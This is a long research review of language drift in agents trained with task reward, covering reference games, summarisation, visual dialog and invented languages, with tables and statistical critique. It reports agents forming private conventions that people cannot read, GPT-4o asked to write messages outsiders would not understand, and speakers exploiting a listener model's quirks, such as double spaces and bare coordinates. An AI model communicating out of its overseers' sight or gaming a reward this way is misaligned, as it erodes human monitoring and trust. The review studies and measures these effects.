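For testing, the team made 1,000 easy pairs of pictures and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the two pictures are more alike. If Jenny is beside a tent in both, "Jenny is beside the tent" is an accurate caption but doesn't help the listener choose between them. In a short trial on difficult pairs, a human listener picked the right picture 81 per cent of the time when given a random human caption of the target, and 97 per cent of the time when given a caption chosen to tell the pictures apart. A speaker that has learnt only to write good captions could therefore still improve through reward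 training.

### Five ways to train a speaker

At one extreme, a speaker learns from reward alone and invents a code, sending ten symbols per message from a set of 100 meaningless symbols. At the other, a captioner learns only from human captions. It has a vocabulary of 2,685 words and describes the target picture without using the other one.

The remaining speakers combine the two kinds of learning. One starts as the captioner and then adjusts all its weights to increase its reward. A second version is also penalized when its word probabilities move away from the original captioner's. Neither version sees the distractor, so they can learn which descriptions tend to work but can't tailor a message to a particular pair.

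Another speaker trains on captions and reward at the same time. The reward always has a weight of 1, and the captions have a weight of either 0.1 or 1.

The last family, the rerankers, leaves the captioner frozen. The captioner proposes 20 sentences about the target, and a small extra network, which sees both pictures, chooses one to send. Only this extra network learns from the reward. It comes in two designs, which choose sentence *s* with probability

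$$\pi(s)\propto p(s\mid u,t)\,p(s\mid u_t)^{\lambda}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi(s)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\,p(s\mid u_t)$$

Here *u* is the pair of pictures, *t* says which one is the target, and *p*(*s*|*u*<sub>t</sub>) is the captioner's probability for the sentence, given the target picture. The design on the left, which the paper calls a product of experts, directly scores how well a sentence suits the pair. The captioner's preferences among the 20 sentences affect this score when λ = 1 but not when λ = 0. The design on the right, the noisy channel, estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the sentence.

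### Success with a joint and a fixed listener

Each speaker trained with its own joint listener. The team also tested the speakers with a single fixed listener, which had learnt from selected human captions. For each target, they chose the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, allowing for length and ignoring common words such as "the".

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener |
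|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 98 | – |
| Captioning only | 77 | 73 |
| Reward tuning, no penalty | 82 | 63 |
| Reward tuning, with penalty | 79 | 77 |
| Captions and reward together, captions weighted 0.1 | 94 | 71 |
| Captions and reward together, captions weighted 1 | 90 | 69 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, λ = 1 | 91 | 83 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83 | 84 |
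| Human captions, chosen at random | 74 | 72 |
| Human captions, chosen by the rule | 73 | 82 |

*Percentage of difficult pairs on which the listener chose the target.*

The invented code did best with a joint listener, which Lazaridou and colleagues attribute to its being under no pressure to resemble English. Compared with plain captioning, reward tuning without the penalty raised success with the joint listener by 5 points but lowered it with the fixed listener by 10. With 1,000 pairs, that 10-point drop is far too large to be chance, though differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table could be. Adding the penalty lowered the tuned speaker's success with the joint listener by 3 points and raised it with the fixed listener by 14.

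The speakers trained on captions and reward together had even wider gaps between the two listeners, of 21 and 23 points, although their messages were much closer to English than the unpenalised speaker's. Bad grammar alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, which widens whenever a speaker and its partner come to rely on something the fixed listener never learnt.

The last two rows of the table give a baseline for the fixed listener's scores. Even with human captions chosen by the same rule as its training captions, it found the target only 82 per cent of the time, so the rerankers' 81 to 84 per cent is about as high as could be expected. A joint listener trained on the same captions reached 73 per cent, probably because the team froze the joint listeners' image networks to prevent further drift but let the fixed listener's image network learn. The joint listeners were therefore probably worse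 at recognising images, so when one of them beats the fixed listener by 20 points, the true effect of private adaptation may be even larger.

Researchers still use this comparison. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* applies it to models that describe another model's internal activity in English. The paper reports that a reader trained with the describing model had an advantage over an outside reader in one of two systems.

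### Training against the fixed listener

The team also retrained four of the speakers using rewards from the fixed listener. Success with that listener rose for all four, from 77 to 81 per cent for penalised reward tuning, from 71 to 80 for captions and reward together (captions weighted 0.1), from 84 to 88 for the noisy-channel reranker and from 81 to 93 for the product-of-experts reranker with λ = 0.

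The 93 per cent is 11 points above what the fixed listener achieved with the best human captions. The reranker may have chosen more useful sentences than the word-overlap rule does, or it may have learnt the listener's quirks. People's success with this speaker also rose, but by only 5 points, so probably both happened.

The retraining left out the unpenalised speaker, so it doesn't show whether a frozen listener alone would have preserved that speaker's English. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, a newer experiment, suggests it would not have. It trained a speaker with about 7 billion parameters against a frozen listener. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the speaker's messages shrank to one or two tokens. Late in training, the reward on held-out pictures rose while results with a separate listener model got worse. With the penalty, the messages averaged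 about five words.

That study's reward encouraged brevity because it credited only the words up to the moment when the listener's estimated gaze first reached the target, plus the marker that ends the message. People used three or four words, and the original model used about 16. Training with this reward shortened the speaker's descriptions to close to human length with the penalty and made them shorter than human descriptions without it. When the researchers rewarded another copy of the speaker only for the listener's final choice, its descriptions grew to about 20 words.

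### Scoring the grammar and the meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by log *p*(*m*), the log-likelihood of a message under a text-only language model, and semantic drift by log *p*(*m*|*i*), its log-likelihood under a model that is also given the target picture. Since the scenes have human captions, they also calculated word overlap, the extent to which a message's words appear in the target's captions. They did this for single words, excluding common ones, and for three-word sequences. Word overlap relies on the captions covering everything true of the picture.

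The table gives each speaker's average scores beside a message that it wrote for one particular target, in which Jenny is wearing a hat.

| Speaker | Sample message | log *p*(*m*) | log *p*(*m*\|*i*) | Single words | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | mike is wearing a hat | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Reward tuning, no penalty | it is camping camping … camping | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
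| Reward tuning, with penalty | mike is sitting on the tent | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Captions (0.1) and reward | mike is jenny on the the tent | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Captions (1) and reward | mike is sitting on the ground | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | the tent is in the tree | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | mike and jenny are sitting on the ground | −8.95 | −7.94 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
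| Noisy channel | jenny is wearing a funny hat | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

The likelihoods appear to be totals for whole messages. If they use natural logarithms, a score of −8.63 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 5,600, and −18.08 to about 1 in 71 million. Length explains only part of the −442 score. The longest human caption has 25 words, and if the "camping" messages were that long, they would average about −18 per word. A five-word caption that scores −8.63 averages about −1.7 per word.

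Unpenalised tuning clearly caused structural drift, and the penalty removed nearly all of it. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because the table has no likelihoods for human captions, and the captioner sets a high baseline by always picking its most probable next word. A speaker that writes "a funny hat" instead of "a hat" also gets a lower likelihood for being more specific. The noisy-channel reranker scored 1.4 lower than the captioner, but its messages overlapped with the human captions at least as much, so the lower score is weak evidence that its English got worse.

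### Where the scores disagree

The two likelihoods rise and fall together because the model that receives the picture also gives low probabilities to ungrammatical text. Subtracting one from the other removes some of this shared effect. For the captioner, the difference is 0.91, which means that knowing the picture makes a typical message about 2.5 times as probable. For the noisy-channel reranker, it is 1.43, or about 4 times as probable. For the speaker with captions weighted 0.1, it is −1.59, so the picture makes the message about a fifth as probable, which suggests a problem with meaning as well as grammar.

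Subtracting the scores can be unreliable for odd text, because they come from separate models that may handle it differently. Unpenalised tuning produced strings of "camping", which were unlike anything in either model's training data, so its difference of +162 doesn't show that the strings describe their targets well.

Single-word overlap ranks the speakers differently. Because it ignores word order, the speaker that wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent" ties for the best score in the table, above the captioner. On the overlap of three-word sequences, that speaker scores well below the captioner. Raising the weight on captions from 0.1 to 1 improved both likelihoods, and Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that this change limited both structural and semantic drift. But single-word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.63, and three-word overlap did not change. The improvement in grammar is convincing,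 but whether meaning also improved depends on which score is used.

The team's example of semantic drift is "The tent is in the tree", in which "tree" stands for the ground. The speaker was a reranker with a frozen captioner, so the captioner must have proposed that sentence without any influence from the reward. The reward could only make the extra network more likely to choose it. If the listener also learnt to respond correctly to such sentences, an ordinary captioning mistake could become a convention without any change in the captioner's weights. One sentence isn't enough to show that this happened, and it would be hard to detect from the likelihoods. The researchers acknowledge that rerankers do well on the semantic score by construction, because their sentences all come from a model that describes the target picture.

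None of these scores depends on the distractor. The team saw this as an advantage because it makes the measures easy to use for other tasks. But a sentence that is true of both pictures can score perfectly, so they needed listeners, including people, to look for pragmatic drift.

### A guessing game without pictures

The summarising game of Stöpler and colleagues, in which a frozen listener answers a question from the speaker's summary, puts a passage in place of the picture. For each summary, the speaker, a language model with 60 million parameters, received a score of

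$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{ROUGE}(a,a^*)-\lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}$$

where ROUGE measures the overlap between the listener's answer *a* and the correct answer *a*\*, and |*s*|/|*c*| is the length of the summary relative to the passage.

A preliminary test helps explain why the length penalty led to telegram style. When the researchers deleted function words from the original passages, the listener's answers got only slightly worse. The speaker could therefore drop many words, such as "the" and "of", and lose little reward. Scrambling the word order hurt the answers more, and heavier scrambling hurt them more still, so the reward did depend on grammar to some extent.

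With no penalty, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70 per cent of it, and their wording moved closer to the original. In this game, copying a human text is an effective strategy, and task reward can pull a speaker towards human language. The reward did not help a speaker that started with little English. When the starting model had been trained on just 70 million tokens, the reward never rose and the output soon became nonsense.

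This design can detect structural drift. The team tracked sentence length, the share of function words and the number of errors found by a grammar checker. They also tested whether the speaker preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, but it scored close to chance before reward training, so its score had little room to fall.

The design has no separate check on meaning, and the published examples suggest that it needed one. In one passage, a NASA orbiter began photographing the Apollo landing sites in 2009 and found every flag still standing except Apollo 11's. One summary gave the year as 2008, and another said the Apollo 11 flags were the ones still standing. Neither mistake would lower the reward if the question was about something else. The examples don't include summaries from before reward training, so these may be ordinary errors of a small model. The equivalent of a grounding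 probe would be a model that checks, before and after training, whether the passage supports each summary. The design would also miss pragmatic drift, because no other listener, human or artificial, read the summaries.

### Models that invent words when asked

Larger models can depart from English without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) gave written instructions to four models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and had them play the guessing game with ten pictures at a time. The pictures were flags, photographs or computer-generated arrangements of simple 3D shapes.

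In the baseline condition, the sender described the target in natural language. With a one-word limit, GPT-4o often invented a word, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph. It did so in 46 per cent of its messages for flags, 14 per cent for photographs and 64 per cent for the solids. With a two-word limit, it invented almost none. Another model, Qwen2-VL, never invented any.

Agents can invent words without forming a working code. Pixtral, the smallest of the four, invented words even more often than GPT-4o for flags and photographs, and described one flag as "zibu kuku yaya bibi". But pairs of Pixtral agents did no better than chance.

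In another condition, the researchers asked the sender to devise a concise language for the ten pictures. It wrote a small dictionary and then used it to describe the target. With messages of about ten characters, pairs of GPT-4o agents found the right flag 89 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent in ordinary language. Receivers that didn't know about the new language did worse, by 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and 30 to 40 for the solids. (A further condition asked for messages that outsiders would not understand.)

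The sender's dictionary defined "redcross" as a red background with a white cross. A receiver with the dictionary correctly chose the Swiss flag, but an uninformed receiver, a copy of the same model without the dictionary, looked for a red cross and chose the wrong flag.

Carmeli and colleagues also tested 15 people without the dictionary. These participants picked the right flag 85 per cent of the time from GPT-4o's ordinary descriptions and 43 per cent of the time from its invented language. The ordinary descriptions could have five words and the invented ones only one, so the drop reflects shorter messages as well as unfamiliar words. GPT-4o, also without the dictionary, scored 97 and 71 per cent. Its lead over people grew from 12 points to 28, which suggests that a model may be better than people at interpreting words it has invented.

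No weights changed, so none of this is language drift in the strict sense, but the same tests could be used on a speaker trained for reward. The rate of new words would detect one kind of structural drift, but it would miss ungrammatical strings of ordinary words, such as "mike is jenny on the the tent", and familiar words with new meanings. Semantic and pragmatic drift would both widen the gap between informed and uninformed receivers, so the gap alone would not distinguish them.

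The dictionary could help separate the two, because researchers can use it to check whether a message is literally false of its target, like "Redcross", or true but with an added private meaning. But it covers only part of what the models write. When GPT-4o could use five words, fewer than half the words in its descriptions of flags came from its own dictionary, and only about one in nine did for the solids.

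## Tests with human listeners and the evidence for pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether people could pick the right picture from the speakers' messages in the two-picture game. People played the listener on the difficult pairs, giving 400 judgments for each speaker. The researchers grouped similar speakers and mixed each group's messages within a session to keep people from learning one speaker's habits.

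In the short trial with human captions, people scored 81 per cent with a random caption and 97 per cent with one that another person had chosen, but each figure came from only 50 rounds. In the main test, people again scored 81 per cent with a random caption, but 87 per cent with one chosen by the word-overlap rule, so people seem to choose captions better than the rule does.

| Speaker | Human success (%) | Joint listener's success minus people's |
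|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 50 | +48 |
| Captioning only | 78 | −1 |
| Reward tuning, no penalty | 62 | +20 |
| Reward tuning, with penalty | 69 | +10 |
| Captions (0.1) and reward | 71 | +23 |
| Captions (1) and reward | 69 | +21 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, λ = 0 | 81 | +11 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, λ = 1 | 78 | +13 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86 | −3 |
| Human captions, chosen at random | 81 | −7 |
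| Human captions, chosen by the rule | 87 | −14 |

In four of these speakers, the reward changed the weights that produce the captions. All four did better than the plain captioner with their joint listeners but worse than it with people. The standard error of a difference between two speakers is about 3 points, so the losses of 7 to 16 points with people are unlikely to be due to chance. Even the speaker that wrote strings of "camping" got people to the target 62 per cent of the time, clearly more often than guessing would, so its messages must still have contained some ordinary meaning.

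The noisy-channel reranker did best with people, achieving 86 per cent success, about the same as the rule-chosen human captions. Yet it had the lowest joint success of the three rerankers, so a researcher choosing by joint success would have picked the wrong one. Success with the fixed listener was a better guide to success with people. The two rates were within a point of each other for four of the speakers, though the fixed listener's was 8 points higher for penalised reward tuning.

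Training against that fixed listener had mixed effects on human listeners' success. It rose from 69 to 75 per cent for penalised reward tuning and from 81 to 86 per cent for the product-of-experts reranker with λ = 0, but hardly changed for the noisy-channel reranker, at 87 per cent. For captions and reward together (captions weighted 0.1), human success fell from 71 to 68 per cent, although the fixed listener's success rose by 9 points.

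### A speaker that can only send true captions

Most of the wide gaps in the table could come from bad grammar or false descriptions. The experiment with true captions rules out both, because its speaker, a product-of-experts reranker, could only choose from captions that people had written for the target picture, at most five of them.

The team trained three versions. In the first, the reward adjusted only the part of the speaker that chooses a caption. In the second, it also adjusted the speaker's image network, which turns pictures into numbers. In the third, both agents' image networks could change. The rest of the listener learnt in all three.

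| What could change | Joint success (%) | Human success (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88 | 92 | −4 |
| Choice of caption and speaker's image network | 92 | 90 | +2 |
| Choice of caption and both image networks | 96 | 88 | +8 |

As more parts of the two agents were allowed to change, the agents succeeded more often together, but people succeeded less often with the same speaker. In the round with "Mike has a hat", a person could only guess between the two pictures. The researchers suggest that the agents had come to read more into the sentence, such as that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target picture had darker pixels.

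A speaker can send such a signal by choosing between true sentences, as in the example of the two dogs. If captions starting with "Mike" had come to mean the darker picture and those starting with "Jenny" the lighter one, a speaker whose target had captions of both kinds could pick the one that showed whether the target was the darker or the lighter picture.

Agents that invent their own codes seem to use such features. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that two agents' internal representations of pictures came to match each other almost perfectly without capturing what kinds of objects the pictures showed. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) cites a further finding that agents still succeeded when the pictures were random noise. Pixel-level cues can therefore be enough to win such a game, so the researchers' guess about "Mike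 has a hat" is reasonable. But those agents had never learnt English, so these results don't show that a speaker choosing human captions relies on the same cues.

### How strong the evidence is

The fall in human success from 92 to 88 per cent is small. If each figure rests on 400 independent judgments, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{400}+\frac{0.88\times0.12}{400}}\approx 0.021$$

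The fall is about 1.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. The paper's main results give 93 per cent for what appears to be the first version, which would make the difference 2.4 standard errors. The middle version adds little, because the slope of a straight line fitted to three evenly spaced points depends only on the first and last. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and another run of the same version might produce different captions.

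The evidence for the rise in joint success is much stronger, since 8 points on 1,000 pairs is nearly seven standard errors. The joint listener's improvement accounts for two thirds of the widening gap, and it need not involve any private meaning. The image networks were first trained on photographs, so a listener that could retrain its own network on these cartoon scenes probably recognised them better.

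In the second version, the listener's image network stayed frozen and joint success still rose by 4 points, so the gain can't have come from better recognition. The speaker must have found captions that suited its listener better, but a caption can do that while keeping its ordinary meaning. If the listener recognises tents well and facial expressions poorly, the speaker gets more reward for mentioning tents, even when "Jenny is crying" would help a person more. People would then do slightly worse even though no sentence had acquired a hidden meaning.

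The gap between joint and human success also has no natural zero. With human captions that no agent had selected, people beat the joint listener by 7 points when the caption was random and by 14 when the rule chose it. A gap of zero can therefore hide some drift. It makes more sense to subtract a baseline:

$$D=(J_{\text{speaker}}-H_{\text{speaker}})-(J_{\text{captions}}-H_{\text{captions}})$$

Here *J* is the joint listener's success and *H* is people's, each measured first with the speaker's messages and then with human captions. The three versions score +3, +9 and +15 against random captions, and +10, +16 and +22 against rule-chosen captions. The order stays the same, but the apparent drift depends heavily on the baseline. Neither baseline is right for the third version, because the listeners behind both had frozen image networks. The missing control is a listener that trains its image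 network on random human captions.

The study of invented flag descriptions by Carmeli and colleagues has the same problem, because GPT-4o already did better than people on ordinary descriptions. When the researchers asked for messages that outsiders would not understand, people scored 31 per cent, their lowest result, and an uninformed GPT-4o scored 53 per cent. That 22-point gap is smaller than the 28-point gap for invented one-word descriptions because GPT-4o's score fell even more than people's did.

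Comparing the trained partner with another network instead of with people is one way around the baseline problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* does this for descriptions of a model's internal activity. In the system where the partner had no advantage over the other network, private conventions couldn't explain why readers failed to tell true accounts from similar false ones, and the descriptions seem to have lacked the details needed to distinguish them. Lazaridou and colleagues could have run a similar check by giving all three versions' captions to their fixed listener, but they report its score only for the first version (85 per cent).

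The "Mike has a hat" example comes from a single round, and a listener that guessed would have been right half the time. A stronger test would collect every round in which the chosen caption was true of both pictures and check whether the joint listener beat 50 per cent. It might do so even without pragmatic drift, since people are more likely to mention a hat when it stands out, and a listener could learn that from their captions. Darkening one picture and seeing whether the listener changed its choice would test the pixel explanation directly.

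The true-captions experiment makes pragmatic drift plausible but does not establish how much of it there was. The effect on people was also modest. They scored 88 per cent with the most heavily trained version, still better than with random captions. Training had taught the speaker to choose helpful captions, and the extra freedom to adapt seems to have reduced that benefit for people.

### Captions that only a machine can use

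A gap between machine and human listeners can arise even when the two agents have never trained together. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) paired an existing captioning model with CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text. CLIP had to find the captioned frame among ten from the same video scene. It succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time with the machine captions and 17.4 per cent with human ones, although the human captioners had seen the other frames and the captioning model had not.

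The machine captions were short and often wrong, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it". The researchers gave these captions to human judges on a subset where CLIP had been right exactly half the time. People scored 12.8 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With human captions, people scored 54.3 per cent and CLIP scored 16.3 per cent.

The figures of 50 and 12.8 per cent exaggerate the difference between CLIP and people, because the researchers deliberately included all of CLIP's successes and only some of its failures. After correcting for this, the estimated human score on the full set is between about 7 and 18 per cent. CLIP scored 27.9, so the captions contained clues that helped it more than they helped people. Dessì and colleagues could not say what the clues were. Both models relied on versions of CLIP's image encoder, which may have led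 them to give weight to the same features.

No reward had changed the captioner, so this is not language drift. But it suggests another possible cause of the gap in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments. Two networks may process pictures in similar ways from the start, and reward training could exploit that similarity without the agents having to develop their own convention.

Rewarding a captioner for helping a machine can also make its captions more useful to people. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) rewarded a captioner when a frozen CLIP model could use its caption to find the target among 100 pictures. People choosing among ten similar pictures then found the right one 47.6 per cent of the time with the finetuned model's captions, 36.2 per cent with its captions from before finetuning, and 42.8 per cent with the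 captions that came with the pictures.

The 11-point gain from training is well beyond chance if each of the 500 test sets had one judgment per type of caption. The 5-point lead over human captions is only about 1.5 standard errors, and those captions were a weak baseline because they were texts attached to pictures on the web. One read "digital art selected for the #". For the same picture, the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

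This captioner stopped imitating a vague style and used many more colour words, which made its captions better for readers. But its score on BLEU, the usual overlap measure, fell from 7.3 to 3.9 against the web captions. A researcher who looked only at BLEU would have mistaken this improvement for harmful drift.

### Training on a model of human gaze

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* tests whether training speakers with a more human-like listener model makes their descriptions easier for people to understand. It compares speakers trained on estimated gaze with speakers trained on an ordinary model that points at an object. People heard each description through a speech synthesiser and clicked on the object they thought it meant.

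| Speaker | Human success (%) | Average words | Separate model's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 75.2 | 15.4 | 45.7 |
| Gaze: credit for words up to the first look at the target | 73.3 | 4.2 | 54.2 |
| Gaze: credit for each word that moves the gaze closer | 75.5 | 4.0 | 51.4 |
| Gaze: credit if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0 | 9.5 | 51.8 |
| Pointing: credit for words up to the first correct point | 66.8 | 2.0 | 46.2 |
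| Pointing: credit for each word that moves the point closer | 73.9 | 4.4 | 52.1 |
| Pointing: credit for the final choice | 86.0 | 18.1 | 61.9 |
| People | 92.5 | 3.4 | 89.0 |

The drop to 4.0 words per description and the rise to 80.0 per cent human success, which the paper's abstract reports together, come from different speakers. One gaze-trained speaker became almost as brief as people without losing success, and another became more successful with descriptions of 9.5 words. Rewarding only the pointing model's final choice raised human success the most, but it also led to longer descriptions. People could therefore benefit without a listener modelled on human eye movements, though such a listener helped to keep the messages short.

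The last column gives results for a model that took no part in the training. It did worse than people with every speaker, so subtracting human success from its success would suggest no drift for any speaker. The changes during training are more informative. With credit for words up to the first look, the model's success rose by 8.5 points while people's fell by 1.9. This model had never been the speaker's partner, so a private convention can't explain the difference.

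Some of the speakers' habits clearly suited the pointing model rather than human listeners. The speaker rewarded for moving the model closer to the target put double spaces in 53 per cent of its descriptions, and sometimes put spaces inside words, which garbled the synthetic speech. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens gave the model more chances to find the target. Another speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which the model had learnt to interpret but people could not use.

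### Conventions that people can learn

Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues report in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* that newcomers can interpret the shorthand names that pairs of people develop in repeated guessing games. If agents' conventions resembled these names, human listeners should do fairly well in a one-message test even if they hadn't seen the conventions develop.

People can also learn a machine's conventions through repeated play. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker in simulated games to prefer the shortest description that worked. The speaker then described photographs to people, who only guessed which one it meant and were told the correct answer after each guess. Over repeated references to the same photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter while people's success rose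 by about 15 per cent.

The speaker built these shorthand names during the game, with the earlier rounds in view, so the listener had seen the longer description behind each name. In Lazaridou and colleagues' test, people saw only the finished message, so the test couldn't measure how quickly they would have learnt the agents' code with feedback.

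## Question-and-answer games about images

In a game with several turns, one agent asks questions and the other answers them. The questioner can follow up on an unclear answer, which a listener that receives a single message can't do. But each turn also gives the agents another chance to adapt to each other's habits, and a mistake stays in the conversation that both agents read before the next turn.

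### Ten rounds about an unseen picture

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) describes a game between a questioner that can't see a picture and an answerer that can. Both start with a one-sentence caption. They then exchange ten questions and answers in English, and after each answer the questioner updates its guess about what the picture looks like.

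The guess is a list of 4,096 numbers. An existing image-recognition network converts the real picture into a list of the same kind, and similar pictures get similar lists. If *d*<sub>t</sub> is the distance between the guess and the real list after round *t*, both agents receive the reward

$$r_t=d_{t-1}-d_t$$

Suppose the distance is 10 after the caption and then 7, 8 and 6 after the first three answers. The rewards are 3, −1 and 2, which add up to the total improvement of 4. Das and colleagues used each reward to update only the exchange that produced it, so that bad exchanges didn't get credit for good ones. As a result, a question gets no reward for information that becomes useful only in a later round.

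The reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. If the questioner has learned to predict a beach whenever the answer to "is it sunny?" is "yes", a false "yes" about a cloudy beach earns both agents a reward.

To test the agents, the team ranked about 9,500 new photographs by their distance from the questioner's guess. The score is the percentage of photographs that are further from the guess than the right one, so random guessing would average 50, as *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality* (2021) notes for a similar version of the game. At a score of 95, about 475 photographs are still closer to the guess than the right one. Reward training raised the score after ten rounds by just over 3 points.

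### The switch from human dialogues to self-play

Both agents first learnt from VisDial, a collection of conversations between pairs of people about 68,000 photographs. At this stage, the training program always gave an agent a human conversation to continue and discarded the agent's reply before the next turn, so the agents never practised recovering from their own mistakes. In self-play, one odd question can lead to an odd answer, and both stay in the conversation for the remaining rounds.

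Das and colleagues therefore introduced self-play gradually. At first, the agents imitated people for nine rounds and trained on task reward only in the tenth and last. With each further pass through the data, the team switched one more round from imitation to reward, until no imitation rounds were left. They found that the agents needed both the pretraining and this gradual switch to produce meaningful dialogue. Without the gradual switch, a single bad question or answer could send the conversation off course.

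They concluded that their agents "do not deviate off English". Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, followed the same schedule with modified networks and a larger version of VisDial, and their agents did drift. One agent asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the other answered "you couldn't be late teens, his".

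Neither paper explains this difference. The gradual switch preserves the agents' English only while some human rounds remain, so the outcome may depend on details of the networks and the training. Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, always used at least four human rounds and also reported that their agents kept to English.

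Agarwal and colleagues asked 61 people to rank dialogues from four systems, using 102 pictures, with 1 as the best rank and 4 as the worst. Before reward training, the agents' average ranks for relevance, grammar and coherence were between 1.97 and 2.20. The reward-trained pair averaged between 3.57 and 3.77, so people usually ranked it last, although the rankings don't measure how bad its English was.

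In the other two systems, either the questioner or the answerer had three partners, and the program picked one at random for each batch of pictures. These systems' average ranks were between 1.83 and 2.35, about the same as before reward training. People ranked the shared agent's language about as well as its partners', even though it trained on every batch and each partner trained on only about a third of them, which might have protected the partners' English. In the colour game, by contrast, training with 30 listeners did not reduce drift.

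### Yes-or-no questions and "Is a glove?"

*GuessWhat?!* (2016) introduced a game in which two players see the same picture. One is secretly assigned an object in it, and the other asks questions to find out which. The answers can only be "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so they can't become ungrammatical. At the end, the questioner guesses the object from a list of up to 20.

In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) used human games to train one network to write questions, one to answer them and one to make the final guess. They then froze the answerer and the guesser and trained the question writer by REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. People succeed in 84.4 per cent of games. On new pictures, the networks' success rate rose from 45 to 62 per cent of that human rate.

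The new questions included "Is a glove?", "Is in the middle?" and "is it on on far right?" Lu and colleagues count "is cat?", a question of the same type, as structural drift. Questions averaged 7.1 tokens before reward training and 4.0 after, but this comparison exaggerates the effect of training because the 7.1 comes from beam search, which looks for the most probable whole question, and the 4.0 apparently doesn't. The number of different words fell from 2,893 to 1,194, which is a fairer comparison because the team sampled words in the same way both times.

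Reward training also shifted the questions towards object types ("is it a person?") and positions ("is it left?"). Strub and colleagues point out that the answerer handles these questions best. It receives the object's type and position but not the picture, so it can't see colours. Asking about position instead of colour is therefore a sensible adaptation, and the words keep their ordinary meanings.

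In one game, though, the question was "Is it girl in white?" and the answerer said "yes", although it could not know what the girl was wearing. The guesser then picked the right girl. If "in white" regularly made no difference to the answer, the phrase would have lost its meaning between these agents, and the reward would not show this.

*Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020) presents a later system that also asks shortened questions, such as "Is a person?" and "Is a truck?", and describes the dialogue as concise. Reward training raised the system's success on new pictures from 50.9 to 71.3 per cent. This structural drift seems harmless, because a person could easily answer such questions.

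Success rates can also rise without any reward for the wording. *Overprotective Training Environments Fall Short at Testing Time* (2021) describes a questioner by Shekhar and colleagues (2019) that uses one shared representation of the picture and the dialogue both to ask questions and to guess. *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations*, by Suglia, Bisk and colleagues (2021), reports that this questioner succeeded in 49.1 per cent of games after training on human dialogues, and that a second version succeeded in 59.8 per cent. An older design succeeded in 41.5 per cent before reward training and 53.5 per cent after it. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a system's language, and Shekhar and colleagues argued for examining the quality of the dialogue separately.

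Suglia and colleagues' system practised against itself, and those games trained the part that guesses. The part that writes questions learnt only from human questions. The success rate still rose from 59.5 to about 64 per cent.

Researchers still use the game with large language models. *Playpen* (2025) includes a version without pictures, in which the player can ask up to seven questions to find a target word in a list.

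### Codes in a toy world

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studies what code two agents develop when they start without English. Their world contains 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The questioner has to find out two of an object's properties, such as its colour and shape, but only the answerer sees the object. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds.

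The agents solved the game perfectly for the objects they trained on, whatever restrictions the researchers imposed. But their codes and their success with new objects varied a great deal.

| Symbols available | Code the agents developed | Success with new objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for each agent | The answerer ignores the questions and gives each object its own pairs of symbols | 25.6 |
| 3 for the questioner, 12 for the answerer | The first question names both properties, and the two answers have meaning only as a pair | 38.5 |
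| 3 for the questioner, 4 for the answerer, which also forgets the first round | Each question names one property, and each answer gives its value | 74.4 |

The agents had no reason to use the vocabulary in the second row as a code that people could read, even though it has one question symbol for each property and one answer symbol for each value. They adopted a compositional code, in which each symbol contributes its own part of the meaning, only when the answerer had few symbols and could no longer tell the rounds apart. In that code, "X" asked for the colour, and "1" in reply always meant blue.

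The test was small. The percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 new objects with six tasks each would give. The first two codes therefore differ by only about ten cases, but the advantage of the compositional code is clear.

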